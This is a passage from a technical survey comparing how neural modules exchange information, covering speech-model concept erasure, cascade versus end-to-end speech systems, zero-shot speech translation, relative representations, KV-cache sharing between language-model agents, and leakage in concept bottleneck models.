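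### Erasing the words

The second test removed information and measured the damage. It used LEACE, a method that finds the directions in a model's hidden vectors that are linearly related to a chosen concept and removes them:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - P(\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average vector, and the matrix P picks out the part that varies with the concept. After this operation, no linear classifier can predict the concept from the vectors better than one that doesn't use them. The study applied the operation at nine layers at once. The table gives Ultravox's accuracy in per cent.

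| Erased | Directions | Sentiment | News | Commonsense | Sarcasm | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 86.1 | 82.9 | 70.4 | 57.2 | 40.8 |
| Text | 159 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Random directions | 159 | 84.6 | 78.9 | 58.6 | 51.2 | 18.9 |
| Loudness and pitch | 2 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 50.8 | 53.2 | 37.7 |

Qwen2-Audio's accuracy also fell to zero on every task when the text was erased. The study concludes that both models need their internal text to perform the tasks.

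That is probably right, but a model that had lost only the content of the recording could still guess between "positive" and "negative" and be right about half the time. An accuracy of zero means that the model no longer gave usable answers, so the erased directions may also be needed for writing any answer, whatever the input. Erasing the same directions while the model answers typed questions would test this.

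A milder erasure, which removed only the 49 directions that predict the letters in time order, gives more believable results. Ultravox then scored 63.8% on sentiment and 44.9% on commonsense questions, while its score on news fell to 9.0%.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Removing the loudness and pitch directions lowered the emotion and sarcasm scores by only three or four points, but lowered sentiment by nearly 16. If Ultravox used those directions to recognise tone of voice, emotion and sarcasm should have fallen the most. One possible explanation is that the word-based tasks used computer-generated speech, in which the directions may capture quirks of the synthetic voice.

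### Noise and human voices

On clean recordings, the cascades did about as well as the speech models on word-based tasks. With noise as loud as the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels), the cascades lost 0.5% to 4.2%, and the speech models lost 3.9% to 12.7%. Gemini did better than the cascade on clean recordings but lost the most from noise on sentiment and commonsense questions.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, found the opposite. Their tasks involve converting a spoken command into a structured instruction, such as an action and the device it applies to. They compared a newer speech model, Qwen2.5-Omni, with a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5, and fine-tuned both language models on the same written commands. The noise was several people talking in the background. The table gives scores out of 100 for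 the versions with 7 billion parameters.

| Task | Speech model, clean | Cascade, clean | Speech model, 0 decibels | Cascade, 0 decibels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple home commands, all parts correct | 99.3 | 98.3 | 65.8 | 60.2 |
| Varied requests, correct intent | 86.0 | 82.0 | 33.3 | 26.1 |
| Varied requests, correct details | 65.1 | 59.8 | 22.4 | 20.7 |
| Smart-home function calls, all parts correct | 90.2 | 89.7 | 55.3 | 44.8 |

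In one noisy recording, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade produced an instruction to deactivate the feet. The end-to-end speech model turned the heat down. If Whisper had passed probabilities instead of text to the cascade's language model, "heat" could have remained available as an interpretation.

The speech model made a different kind of mistake, such as choosing rock when a user asked for rap music, a request that Whisper transcribed correctly. With the smaller, 3-billion-parameter models, the speech model had no advantage on details in heavy noise (20.2 against 20.4). It was 18% to 20% faster per request than the cascade, although the cascade equivalence study describes cascades as cheaper and quicker.

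The two noise results come from different models and tasks, so either could be typical. The cascade in the second comparison was at a disadvantage because its language model had been trained only on correct text. An engineer could remove this disadvantage by also training the model on Whisper's mistakes. Training on faulty input greatly helped the phoneme systems of Dong and colleagues.

The synthetic speech in the cascade equivalence study may have helped its cascades. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, asked systems the same 214 questions about passages read once by a computer voice and once by people. The recordings did not contain the answers to 126 of the questions, and the systems were allowed to say they didn't know. The table shows how often they answered those questions anyway.

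| System | Computer voice | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper and Qwen2.5 | 11.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 78.6% | 72.2% |

The cascade looks far more careful than the speech model with the computer voice, but most of that advantage disappears with human readers. The cascade's accuracy on the answerable questions also fell more, by 22.7 points compared with 9.1 for the speech model. Whisper made more errors on the human recordings, especially in names, and transcribed "Monterey" as "Ontario". Nesterenko and colleagues used one synthetic voice system and a medium-sized Whisper model, so the size of the effect may differ with other systems. Still, high agreement between a speech model and a cascade on synthetic speech is weak evidence that they would agree as closely on real calls.

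### Do speech models use the voice?

The cascade equivalence study concludes that current speech models retain information about how people speak but fail to use it. Its sarcasm results don't fully support this, because Gemini and Phi-4-Multimodal both beat the cascade. The study tested hidden vectors only in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, whose accuracies of 57.2% and 52.8% on sarcasm were close to guessing, so its conclusion fits those two models but is too broad for all four.

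Newer commercial systems often ignore the voice too. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni in simulated phone calls. In one, the system plays an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call, and the caller insists through tears that nothing is wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five attempts. They also approved a bank transfer from a frightened caller in 19 of 20 attempts. When asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed or frightened, three of the four reliably distinguished the emotional recordings from the calm ones, so the information was available to them but rarely changed what they did.

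With only three scenarios, that study can't say how common the problem is. VoxParity has 183, from 14 kinds of business, and Mangla ran 28 systems on it in September 2026. Each call has a correct action that depends on the sound. To separate use of the voice from general competence, the test compares each system's score on the audio with its score on the exact transcript, then subtracts the same difference for a cascade:

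$$\text{gain} = (\text{audio} - \text{transcript})_{\text{system}} - (\text{audio} - \text{transcript})_{\text{cascade}}$$

Of the 23 systems that could also take typed input, 11 had a gain reliably above zero, but neither of the two OpenAI systems in the 23 did. On calls where the sound mattered, the median score across all 28 systems was 0.34 out of 1, the same as the cascade's, and the best was 0.57. Nearly all the gains came from calls whose instructions specified how to respond to the sound, for example by checking the age of a caller with a child's voice.

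The best systems of September 2026 therefore use more than the words, which the tests on older models could not show. They still miss a lot, and in the leading systems most of the lost score comes from what happens after recognition. Mangla estimates that perfect recognition of the sounds would add 0.04 to the score for the top four systems, and perfect decisions based on the sounds they already recognise would add 0.28.

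A transcript can also include information about the voice if someone writes it down. Mangla added a sentence to the prompt describing how the caller sounded or what else was audible. With the exact transcript and this note, the cascade's language model, which never receives audio, scored 0.76, well above the best speech system without a note. Its whole input was text that a person could read and check.

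The notes came from the instructions used to generate the recordings, so they were more reliable than any system's description would be. A recogniser that adds tags for emotions and background sounds gave the cascade an advantage of only 0.06. When Gemini 3.7 Flash described each call before acting, its score rose by about 0.03, but its notes often understated what was audible. For example, it described a sobbing caller as "stressed and weary". A text interface that conveys the voice would need a module that describes it much more accurately.

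## Reuse through shared continuous representations

Hidden vectors can carry more information than a transcript, but they failed in the encoder swaps because separately trained networks use different coordinates. Using named units is one way to solve this problem. Separately built modules can also match the vectors of a common reference model, represent each input by comparing it with the same set of examples, or learn a translation between their hidden states.

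### A speech encoder for a frozen translator

Tsiamas, Gállego and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Zero-shot End-to-End Speech Translation*, used NLLB as the common reference. NLLB is a text translation model that covers about 200 languages and has a vocabulary of 256,000 word pieces. Their system, ZeroSwot, replaces NLLB's input embeddings with vectors that a speech encoder computes from audio. They kept NLLB frozen and trained the encoder on English recordings with transcripts, without any translated speech.

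The first step uses CTC to convert the speech into about as many vectors as the text has word pieces. The encoder labels each time step with a letter and learns to output a separator wherever NLLB's vocabulary would split the text. For example, "Random Sentence." becomes "rand", "om", "sent", "ence" and an unknown symbol for the full stop. With only 30 labels, CTC divides the speech in the same way as NLLB's input. The system averages neighbouring steps with the same letter, deletes the blanks and cuts the sequence at the separators. A small transformer then turns each group of letters into one vector.

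The second step, optimal transport, gives these vectors their content. During training, NLLB's text encoder processes both the speech vectors and the embeddings of the correct transcript, and the loss measures how far apart the two results are. The sequences can still differ in length, so the method can't simply compare the first vector with the first, the second with the second and so on. It spreads a total weight of 1 evenly over each sequence and looks for the cheapest way to move the weight from one to the other. For n speech vectors $\mathbf{s}_i$ and m text vectors $\mathbf{x}_j$,

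$$W = \min_{Z} \sum_{i,j} Z_{ij}\,\lVert \mathbf{s}_i - \mathbf{x}_j \rVert^2$$

where $Z_{ij}$ is the weight that moves from i to j. Every speech vector gives up 1/n and every text vector receives 1/m.

Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with 0, 1 and 5 for the speech and 1 and 5 for the text. Moving the weight of 1/3 from 0 to 1 adds 1/3 to the transport cost. The text's 1 then has room for only another 1/6, so half of the weight at the speech's 1 must move to 5, which adds 16/6 and brings the total to 3. If the CTC step had merged 0 and 1 into their average, 0.5, the total would be only 0.125. Most of the original transport cost came from the extra vector, not from a difference in content.

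Shuffling either sequence leaves this distance unchanged, so it ignores word order. *Pre-training for Speech Translation* (Le, Gong and colleagues, 2023) combined CTC with optimal transport a year before ZeroSwot. To account for order, it added each vector's position in the sentence to the comparison, and ZeroSwot does the same.

The next table gives average BLEU scores for translating English talks from the MuST-C collection into eight languages with the larger version of NLLB. The columns differ in how much data from the talks the researchers used. For the third column, they fine-tuned NLLB on translated transcripts before freezing it.

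| System | No data from the talks | Transcribed talks | Transcribed talks, NLLB fine-tuned | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with a CTC recogniser | 24.7 | 27.5 | 26.5 | 0.66 |
| Cascade with an encoder-decoder recogniser | 26.5 | 31.1 | 33.2 | 0.82 |
| ZeroSwot | 27.4 | 31.4 | 32.9 | 0.78 |

ZeroSwot clearly beat the cascade with a CTC recogniser, but a cascade with a better recogniser came within a point of it in every column. The best end-to-end system trained on translated speech, among those with scores for all eight languages, averaged 30.5. It had roughly a tenth as many parameters as ZeroSwot, so its lower score is weak evidence about the training method. On CoVoST 2, translating from English into 15 languages, ZeroSwot scored 31.2, between the first large version of SeamlessM4T (30.6) and the second (31.7).

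Further training on translated speech raised ZeroSwot's German score from 30.1 to 32.0, which suggests roughly how much keeping the translator frozen had lowered it. The gain was only 0.2 points when the researchers had already fine-tuned the translator, NLLB, on text from the talks.

The length of the speech sequence matters less than the small example suggests. With the smaller NLLB, the full method averaged 29.6 BLEU, and removing compression lowered the score only to 28.9, even though the speech sequences were then eleven times as long as the text.

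A person can read the letters ZeroSwot predicts, but the system uses them only to group the time steps. NLLB receives the vectors, which can be right where the letters are wrong. Looking up the word piece closest to each vector might not make the vectors readable, because the loss compares the two sequences only from the middle layers of NLLB's text encoder onwards, so the vectors that enter the encoder don't have to lie near any word's embedding.

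Tsiamas and colleagues point out that an encoder trained to imitate text keeps no information about tone of voice. ZeroSwot's vectors therefore lack this information, as a transcript does, and they are not readable either. ZeroSwot's main advantage over a good cascade is that it is slightly faster.

The developer of the speech encoder needs NLLB's weights and its rules for splitting words, rather than a vocabulary. The researchers trained a separate encoder, with 350 million trainable parameters, for each size of NLLB, but each encoder works for every language NLLB can translate into. On FLEURS, translating English speech into 88 languages, ZeroSwot averaged 20.1 BLEU, compared with 20.2 for a strong cascade and 24.8 for NLLB given the correct transcript.

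### Learned codes for speech and text

Two years before ZeroSwot, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Discrete Cross-Modal Alignment Enables Zero-Shot Speech Translation* that continuous vectors work badly for this kind of transfer. Their system instead represents speech and text with a shared set of learned discrete codes. An attention layer summarises a sentence of any length as 64 vectors, and for each vector the system picks one of the 50 entries in each of 128 codebooks. Training on transcribed speech teaches it to pick the same entries for a recording as for its transcript. The decoder learns from text alone to translate the codes.

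From English to German, this system scored 22.4 BLEU. A similar system that aligned continuous vectors scored 13.5, and a cascade 23.5. The number of codebooks mattered a great deal:

| Codebooks | Text translation, BLEU | Speech translation, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 26.7 | 18.5 |
| 64 | 27.4 | 21.5 |
| 128 | 28.0 | 22.4 |
| 256 | 27.8 | 19.8 |

With two codebooks, text translation fell to 4.5, so a small code loses too much meaning. With 256, the codes still worked for text but less well for speech, presumably because the speech encoder had more choices to match.

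These codes represent each sentence as 8,192 choices among 50 unnamed entries, so the interface is discrete but not readable. It is also wide. Each choice can carry 5.6 bits, which gives the codes a capacity of about 46,000 bits per sentence, whereas a sentence of 30 word pieces from a vocabulary of 10,000 needs about 400. As with HuBERT's clusters, another team would have to copy the codebooks to use these codes.

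ZeroSwot's results weaken the conclusion about continuous vectors. Its smallest model averaged 28.4 BLEU over eight languages, compared with 21.2 for the learned codes, when both systems used transcripts of the talks but no translations. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ZeroSwot could use NLLB. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra modules in their design prevent direct use of an existing text model.

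### Characters and a shared sentence vector

In *Improving Language and Modality Transfer in Translation by Character-level Modeling*, Tsiamas, Dale and Costa-jussà (2025) returned to named units, but used much smaller ones, characters. They started from SONAR, which encodes a sentence in any of 200 languages as a single vector of 1,024 numbers and decodes that vector into a translation. They trained a text encoder that reads characters and reproduces SONAR's vectors, then connected it to MMS, a CTC recogniser for more than 1,000 languages that outputs characters.

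The connection merges steps with the same most likely character and deletes the blanks. For each remaining step, it averages the text encoder's character embeddings, weighted by MMS's probabilities, as in the weighted-embedding input of 2019. This calculation uses only two existing layers, one from MMS and one from the text encoder, so the connection can work without any training. The next table gives average xCOMET scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for translating FLEURS speech into English.

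| System | 11 languages with the least speech data | All 33 languages |
|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T, second large version | 0.829 | 0.873 |
| MMS transcript passed as plain text | 0.833 | 0.866 |
| Probabilities, untrained connection | 0.772 | 0.812 |
| Probabilities, trained connection | 0.837 | 0.875 |
| Probabilities, trained connection, extra data | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| Probabilities and hidden vectors, extra data | 0.853 | 0.889 |

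Without any training of the combined system, the connection beat Whisper (0.714). But the same two modules did much better when MMS passed its transcript as text. The text encoder had trained on whole characters, including wrong ones that the researchers inserted to imitate recognition errors, and never on mixtures of embeddings. Training the connection's 200,000 parameters was enough to make passing probabilities work slightly better than passing text.

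MMS has about 64 characters per language, so a person could inspect every probability at a given step. But once training has changed both layers of the connection, with no CTC loss to tie each unit to its character, the values between the layers may no longer be reliable character probabilities. The version in the last row also lets a transformed copy of MMS's hidden vectors bypass the characters. This version needs enough data to be useful. Without the extra 2,000 examples per language, its score on the 11 languages with the least data dropped to 0.615.

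The second interface, SONAR's sentence vector, is the shared standard in this system. The original text encoder, the character encoder and the speech encoder can all feed the same decoder, because the character and speech encoders were trained to match the text encoder's vectors. A new encoder therefore needs to be trained to match SONAR only once, not separately for each decoder that uses these vectors. People can't read the vector's 1,024 numbers, but the decoder can turn them into a sentence in a language the reader knows. That sentence shows how the decoder interprets the vector, but not everything the vector contains.

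A vocabulary can help train a continuous interface even if no discrete units cross it afterwards. In *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model*, Khurdula, Singh and colleagues (2026) connected a frozen Whisper encoder to DiffusionGemma, a language model with 26 billion parameters that refines a whole text in parallel. They kept the model's original weights frozen and trained a connecting network and small LoRA matrices. Training stalled at first because DiffusionGemma's attention layers had learned to ignore the meaningless audio vectors, so almost no corrections reached the connecting network to make the vectors meaningful. They then added a CTC loss, computed by passing the vectors directly through the model's output layer. This ended the stall within a few hundred steps, and the finished system had a WER of 6.6% on the easier part of LibriSpeech.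 The system doesn't use the CTC predictions after training.

### Similarities to shared examples

Relative representations, the method of Moschella and colleagues, need no reference model. The developers of two networks agree on a list of example inputs, called anchors. Each network then describes a new input by how similar its vector is to the vectors of the anchors:

$$\mathbf{r}(x) = \big(\cos(\mathbf{e}_x, \mathbf{e}_{a_1}),\; \dots,\; \cos(\mathbf{e}_x, \mathbf{e}_{a_k})\big)$$

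Here $\mathbf{e}_x$ is the network's vector for the input, $\mathbf{e}_{a_1}$ to $\mathbf{e}_{a_k}$ are its vectors for the k anchors, and cos is cosine similarity. The receiving module receives these k similarities instead of the original vector, so the two networks' vectors can have different dimensions.

In the following example, network B uses network A's coordinates, rotated by 90 degrees and doubled. Network C uses A's coordinates with the first coordinate tripled.

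| Network | Input | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Similarities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.60, 0.80 |
| B | (−8, 6) | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 0.60, 0.80 |
| C | (9, 4) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.91, 0.41 |

A decoder trained on A's similarities would work equally well with B, although the original vectors look nothing alike. It would decode C incorrectly, because stretching one coordinate changes the angles. *Relative Representations* (2024), a later mathematical study, states explicitly that the method relies on the observation that the vectors of different networks usually differ only by rotation and overall scale.

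Replacing each word's FastText or Word2Vec vector with its similarities to 300 random anchor words raised the average cosine similarity between the two models' vectors for the same word from 0.01 to 0.86. Moschella and colleagues then joined modules from different networks without further training. In one test, they trained a classifier to tell positive English product reviews from negative ones, then gave it vectors from an encoder for another language. The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. The table gives F-scores, for which 100 is perfect and guessing gives about 50.

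| Encoder | Ordinary vectors | Similarities to anchors |
|---|---|---|
| English (the classifier's own) | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 |

The method reduced accuracy only slightly when no modules were exchanged. With exchanged modules, it worked fairly well for Spanish but lost much of the accuracy for Japanese. Sentence pairs from Wikipedia also worked as anchors, with scores of 78.5, 70.4 and 66.3 for the three foreign languages, so the anchors need not resemble the task.

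Scores fell more on harder tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs, classifiers scored between 73 and 82 with their own encoders and between 31 and 62 with other networks' encoders. These swaps worked far better than swaps with ordinary vectors, which scored below 0.1 where they were possible, but the loss is still too large for most uses.

Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, blame the cosine and the random choice of anchors. In place of the cosine they use

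$$s(x, a) = (\mathbf{e}_x - \boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\mathbf{e}_a - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average of a network's vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. When network C triples a coordinate, the products in that coordinate become nine times as large, but so does the variance that divides them. The same cancellation works for every invertible matrix, with or without a shift. This covers all the changes of coordinates that an ordinary decoder can absorb during training, whereas the cosine covers only those that preserve angles. In practice, the researchers use a slightly altered covariance to keep the calculation stable, so the cancellation isn't exact.

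They also replace single examples with learned anchors. Each is a weighted average of many examples, with the same weights for every network. Both changes are necessary, because the new formula often did worse than the cosine when the anchors were random. Together they made a large difference:

| Encoder | Classifier trained with | Original method | Improved method | Encoder's own classifier, ordinary vectors |
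|---|---|---|---|---|
| RexNet (images) | ViT-base | 53.1 | 78.3 | 81.6 |
| ViT-small (images) | RexNet | 71.1 | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| French reviews | English reviews | 68.6 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| English reviews | Chinese reviews | 71.7 | 88.3 | 90.3 |

The image scores are for 20 broad categories, an easier task than ImageNet.

Svendsen and colleagues also tried small language models, including GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma. They took one model's similarities for a sentence and looked for the closest match among another model's. Depending on the pair of models, the original method found the right sentence between 0.3% and 9.9% of the time, and the improved method between 82% and 96%. The researchers overstate this result when they describe it as nearly lossless transfer. The sentences came from templates, and the researchers did not test writing text from another model's vectors, which is much harder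 than finding a matching sentence.

These methods rely on shared examples instead of a vocabulary. Both networks must process the same inputs, or corresponding ones, such as a review and its translation. The original method needs a few hundred examples. In the image test, the improved method kept benefiting from more examples until it had 5,000 to 10,000. Svendsen and colleagues add that success is not guaranteed if the two networks' vectors differ by a strongly curved transformation.

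The receiving module must also have been trained on similarities from the start, so the method can't connect two already-trained networks whose decoders take ordinary vectors as input. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* covers later methods that remove this restriction by using the paired examples to calculate a direct translation from one network's vectors to the other's.

Relative representations are more readable than hidden vectors. If one of the 300 numbers is high, a person can look up its anchor and see, for example, that the network treats a new photograph as similar to a certain picture of a lorry. The person can't tell from the number whether the similarity is in the shape, the colour or the background. Learned anchors lose most of this readability, because each is a blend of many pictures.

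### Language models that exchange caches

Language models that work together usually communicate in text. The sender has to generate its message one token at a time, and the receiver has to process it again from the beginning. But the sender already has a KV cache, which stores each layer's keys and values for every position in the text so that later attention steps can use them. Several groups have tried passing this cache directly to the receiver.

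Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, did so between different models. Both models first process the same question. A trained network, the fuser, combines the sender's cache with the receiver's and adds the result to the receiver's cache:

$$C'_n = C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\, S_{g(n)}\big)$$

$C_n$ is the receiver's cache at layer n, $S_{g(n)}$ is the sender's cache at the corresponding layer, and $F_n$ is the fuser for that layer. A learned switch controls whether the fuser adds anything at each layer. The researchers kept both language models frozen and trained the fuser on 500,000 examples of general instructions and answers.

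On four multiple-choice benchmarks, average accuracy with the cache was 6.4% to 14.2% higher than that of the individual models and about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than with written messages. In one timed test with two very small models, an exchange took 445 milliseconds with the cache and 1,596 with text, mostly because writing the message took 1,312 milliseconds. The accuracy comparison with text somewhat favours the cache, because the fuser was trained while the text exchange involved no training.

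Each fuser is an adapter for one sender and one receiver, so ten models would need 90 fusers to all exchange caches with each other, but none to exchange written messages.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) avoids adapters by using copies of one model, each with a different role. In one arrangement of its system, LatentMAS, a planner, a critic and a refiner work on a problem in turn, and a solver writes the answer. Each of the first three feeds the vector from its last layer back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps, instead of writing text. It then passes its whole cache to the next agent.

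A vector from the last layer doesn't look like an input embedding, so LatentMAS first multiplies it by a matrix:

$$W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{+}\, W_{\text{in}}$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ contains the model's input embedding for every word piece, and $W_{\text{out}}$ contains the output layer's vector for each one. The plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. The result is the matrix that best converts output vectors into input embeddings across the vocabulary. The agents don't exchange word pieces, but the vocabulary still supplies the pairs of matching vectors, much as the anchors do in relative representations.

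Across nine benchmarks, Zou and colleagues report accuracy up to 14.6% higher than the alternatives, 71% to 84% fewer word pieces of output and answers about four times as fast. The accuracy gain was small where the models were already good. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, LatentMAS and the same agents with written messages had these scores:

| Model | Written messages | LatentMAS |
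|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.0% | 99.4% |

Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless, which holds because the receiver has the same weights as the sender and would have computed the same keys and values itself. This reasoning does not apply to exchanges between different models. Fu and colleagues plotted the key-value caches of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, two models from the same family, and found them far apart until a trained network converted one into the other.

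Later work has kept the single shared model. *SkillMem* (2026) builds on the LatentMAS procedure, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses the same four roles with copies of one model. Much of this work tries to reduce the amount of data that agents pass on. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) explains that each agent adds its own instructions and reasoning to the cache it inherited, so the cache grows with every handover unless the system removes something.

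The size of the caches can cancel much of the gain in speed. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) measured exchanges between copies of Qwen3-4B. The copies were more accurate with caches than with written messages, but only about a fifth faster, at 2.4 seconds against 3.0. Each cache exchange moved an average of 279 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for a written message. Moving that much data is manageable on one machine but slow between data centres.

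Models with different weights still need a trained converter. *Vision Wormhole* (2026) reviews several designs, including Cache-to-Cache, that each learn to convert the sender's cache into a form that suits the receiver. In some designs, the converter first learns to reconstruct caches and then to support good answers.

A person can read almost nothing that passes through this kind of interface. Zou and colleagues calculate that one of their vectors can express as much as 236 tokens of text in the smallest Qwen3 model they used and 471 in the largest. These figures depend on an assumption about how models represent concepts, and they describe theoretical capacity rather than what the agents actually send. Still, a full written record of 80 such vectors could be far too long to check.

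Even when a text is known, its cache can contain information that the text does not. Fu and colleagues gave a model some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache before the model answered. Accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 58.4% when the model had never processed the examples and 63.4% when it kept their cache. The question's cache had retained most of the benefit of the examples, although the question's wording was the same in all three conditions.

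## Concept bottleneck models and the information their labels do not show

A concept bottleneck model puts a short list of named attributes between two modules, for example whether a bird has black wings. The second module receives only the scores for those attributes, which people can read, unlike the caches that language models exchange. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to build one from an ordinary image network by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept. This is also grounding, but it uses whole attributes instead of word pieces.

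Koh and colleagues tried two tasks. In one, the model grades the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had scored, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the other, it identifies the species of a photographed bird from 200 options, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers set each attribute by majority vote within a species. For example, if most crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings.

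### Three ways to train the two modules

The concept encoder turns the image into concepts, and the label predictor turns the concepts into an answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train them:

- In independent training, the encoder learns from images with concept labels, and the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. The two modules first work together when the finished system runs.
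- In sequential training, the encoder learns first. The label predictor then learns from the encoder's output.
- In joint training, both learn at once from a weighted sum of their losses:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

With a small λ, training gives more weight to correct answers than to correct concepts. The table shows the errors on new images. The knee column gives the root mean square error (RMSE), a typical size of error, in grades.

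| Training | Knee grade, RMSE | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept units, so its last figure comes from small classifiers that Koh and colleagues trained to predict the concepts from its hidden vectors.

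On the X-rays, the concept models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network. On the birds, joint training lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and independent training by 6.5. The independent result is also a kind of swap test, because the label predictor was trained without any encoder. It should work with any other encoder that predicts the same concepts about as accurately.

Named concepts also helped when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of scenery for training, then reassigned the scenery for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the joint concept model misclassified 48.2%.

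### Correcting a concept by hand

If a radiologist notices that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can change that value, and the label predictor will compute a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the radiologists' scores. Two corrections per X-ray lowered the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten concepts were corrected, the independently trained model did best, presumably because its label predictor had learned from true values.

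Corrections were more awkward in the bird task because the label predictor in the sequential and joint models received raw scores from before the conversion to probabilities. A "yes" with complete certainty would need an infinite score, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Passing probabilities instead made corrections more effective, but raised the joint model's error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

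These simulations assume that the person correcting the model is always right, but even accurate corrections can increase its error. In a joint model for X-rays with λ lowered to 0.01, replacing predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found that corrections were generally most effective in independently trained models. On SkinCon, a collection of skin images, corrections raised the average error of sequential and joint models.

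### How one score can answer two questions

A true correction can make the answer worse if the label predictor was using the score for something besides the concept. This is leakage.

Suppose a model must tell sparrows from bats and has only one concept, "has wings". The correct value is "yes" for both, so the concept can't separate them. But the encoder outputs a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes". If it gives sparrows 0.9 and bats 0.6, every concept prediction is correct, and a label predictor with a threshold of 0.75 also classifies every animal correctly.

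Joint training rewards this arrangement. The concept loss is the negative logarithm of the score for the right value, as in the earlier examples.

| Scores for sparrow and bat | Average concept loss | Task loss | Total with λ = 1 | Total with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.693 | 0.798 | 0.694 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.308 | about 0 | 0.308 | 0.003 |

The lower score for bats triples the concept loss but nearly eliminates the task loss. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 on the bird data, so training did little to discourage such a code. Their concept error would not have revealed it, since both scores round to "yes".

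Suppose a person looks at a photo of a bat and corrects the score from 0.6 to 1. The label predictor then outputs "sparrow".

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a version with two concepts. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, but an encoder can score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs. Anyone who wanted to explain the answer or replace the encoder would need to know how that particular encoder scores the concepts, much as with the log-probability decoders of 2019.

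### Evidence from X-rays and digits

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested for leakage by training models on knee X-rays with only one concept each and comparing them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. If the bottleneck passes on only the concept, a model that estimates the concept from the X-ray should do no better than one given the true value.

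| Label predictor's input | RMSE with one concept | RMSE with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model's score | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model's score | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model's score | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True value | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model was more accurate than a predictor given the true value of every concept. It was nearly as accurate with one named unit as with ten, so most of the information passing through that one unit was unrelated to the concept it was named for.

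Margeloiu and colleagues consider the sequential models similar to the true-value predictor, and conclude that training the encoder without the task removes the incentive to leak. But the sequential models beat that predictor for nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09. Some of this advantage could be legitimate, since a score of 1.5 may describe a borderline bone spur better than a label of 1 or 2.

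Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential models can leak too. The task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". A label predictor given these correct values could do no better than chance, which was 50% accuracy, but with the encoder's scores it reached 69%.

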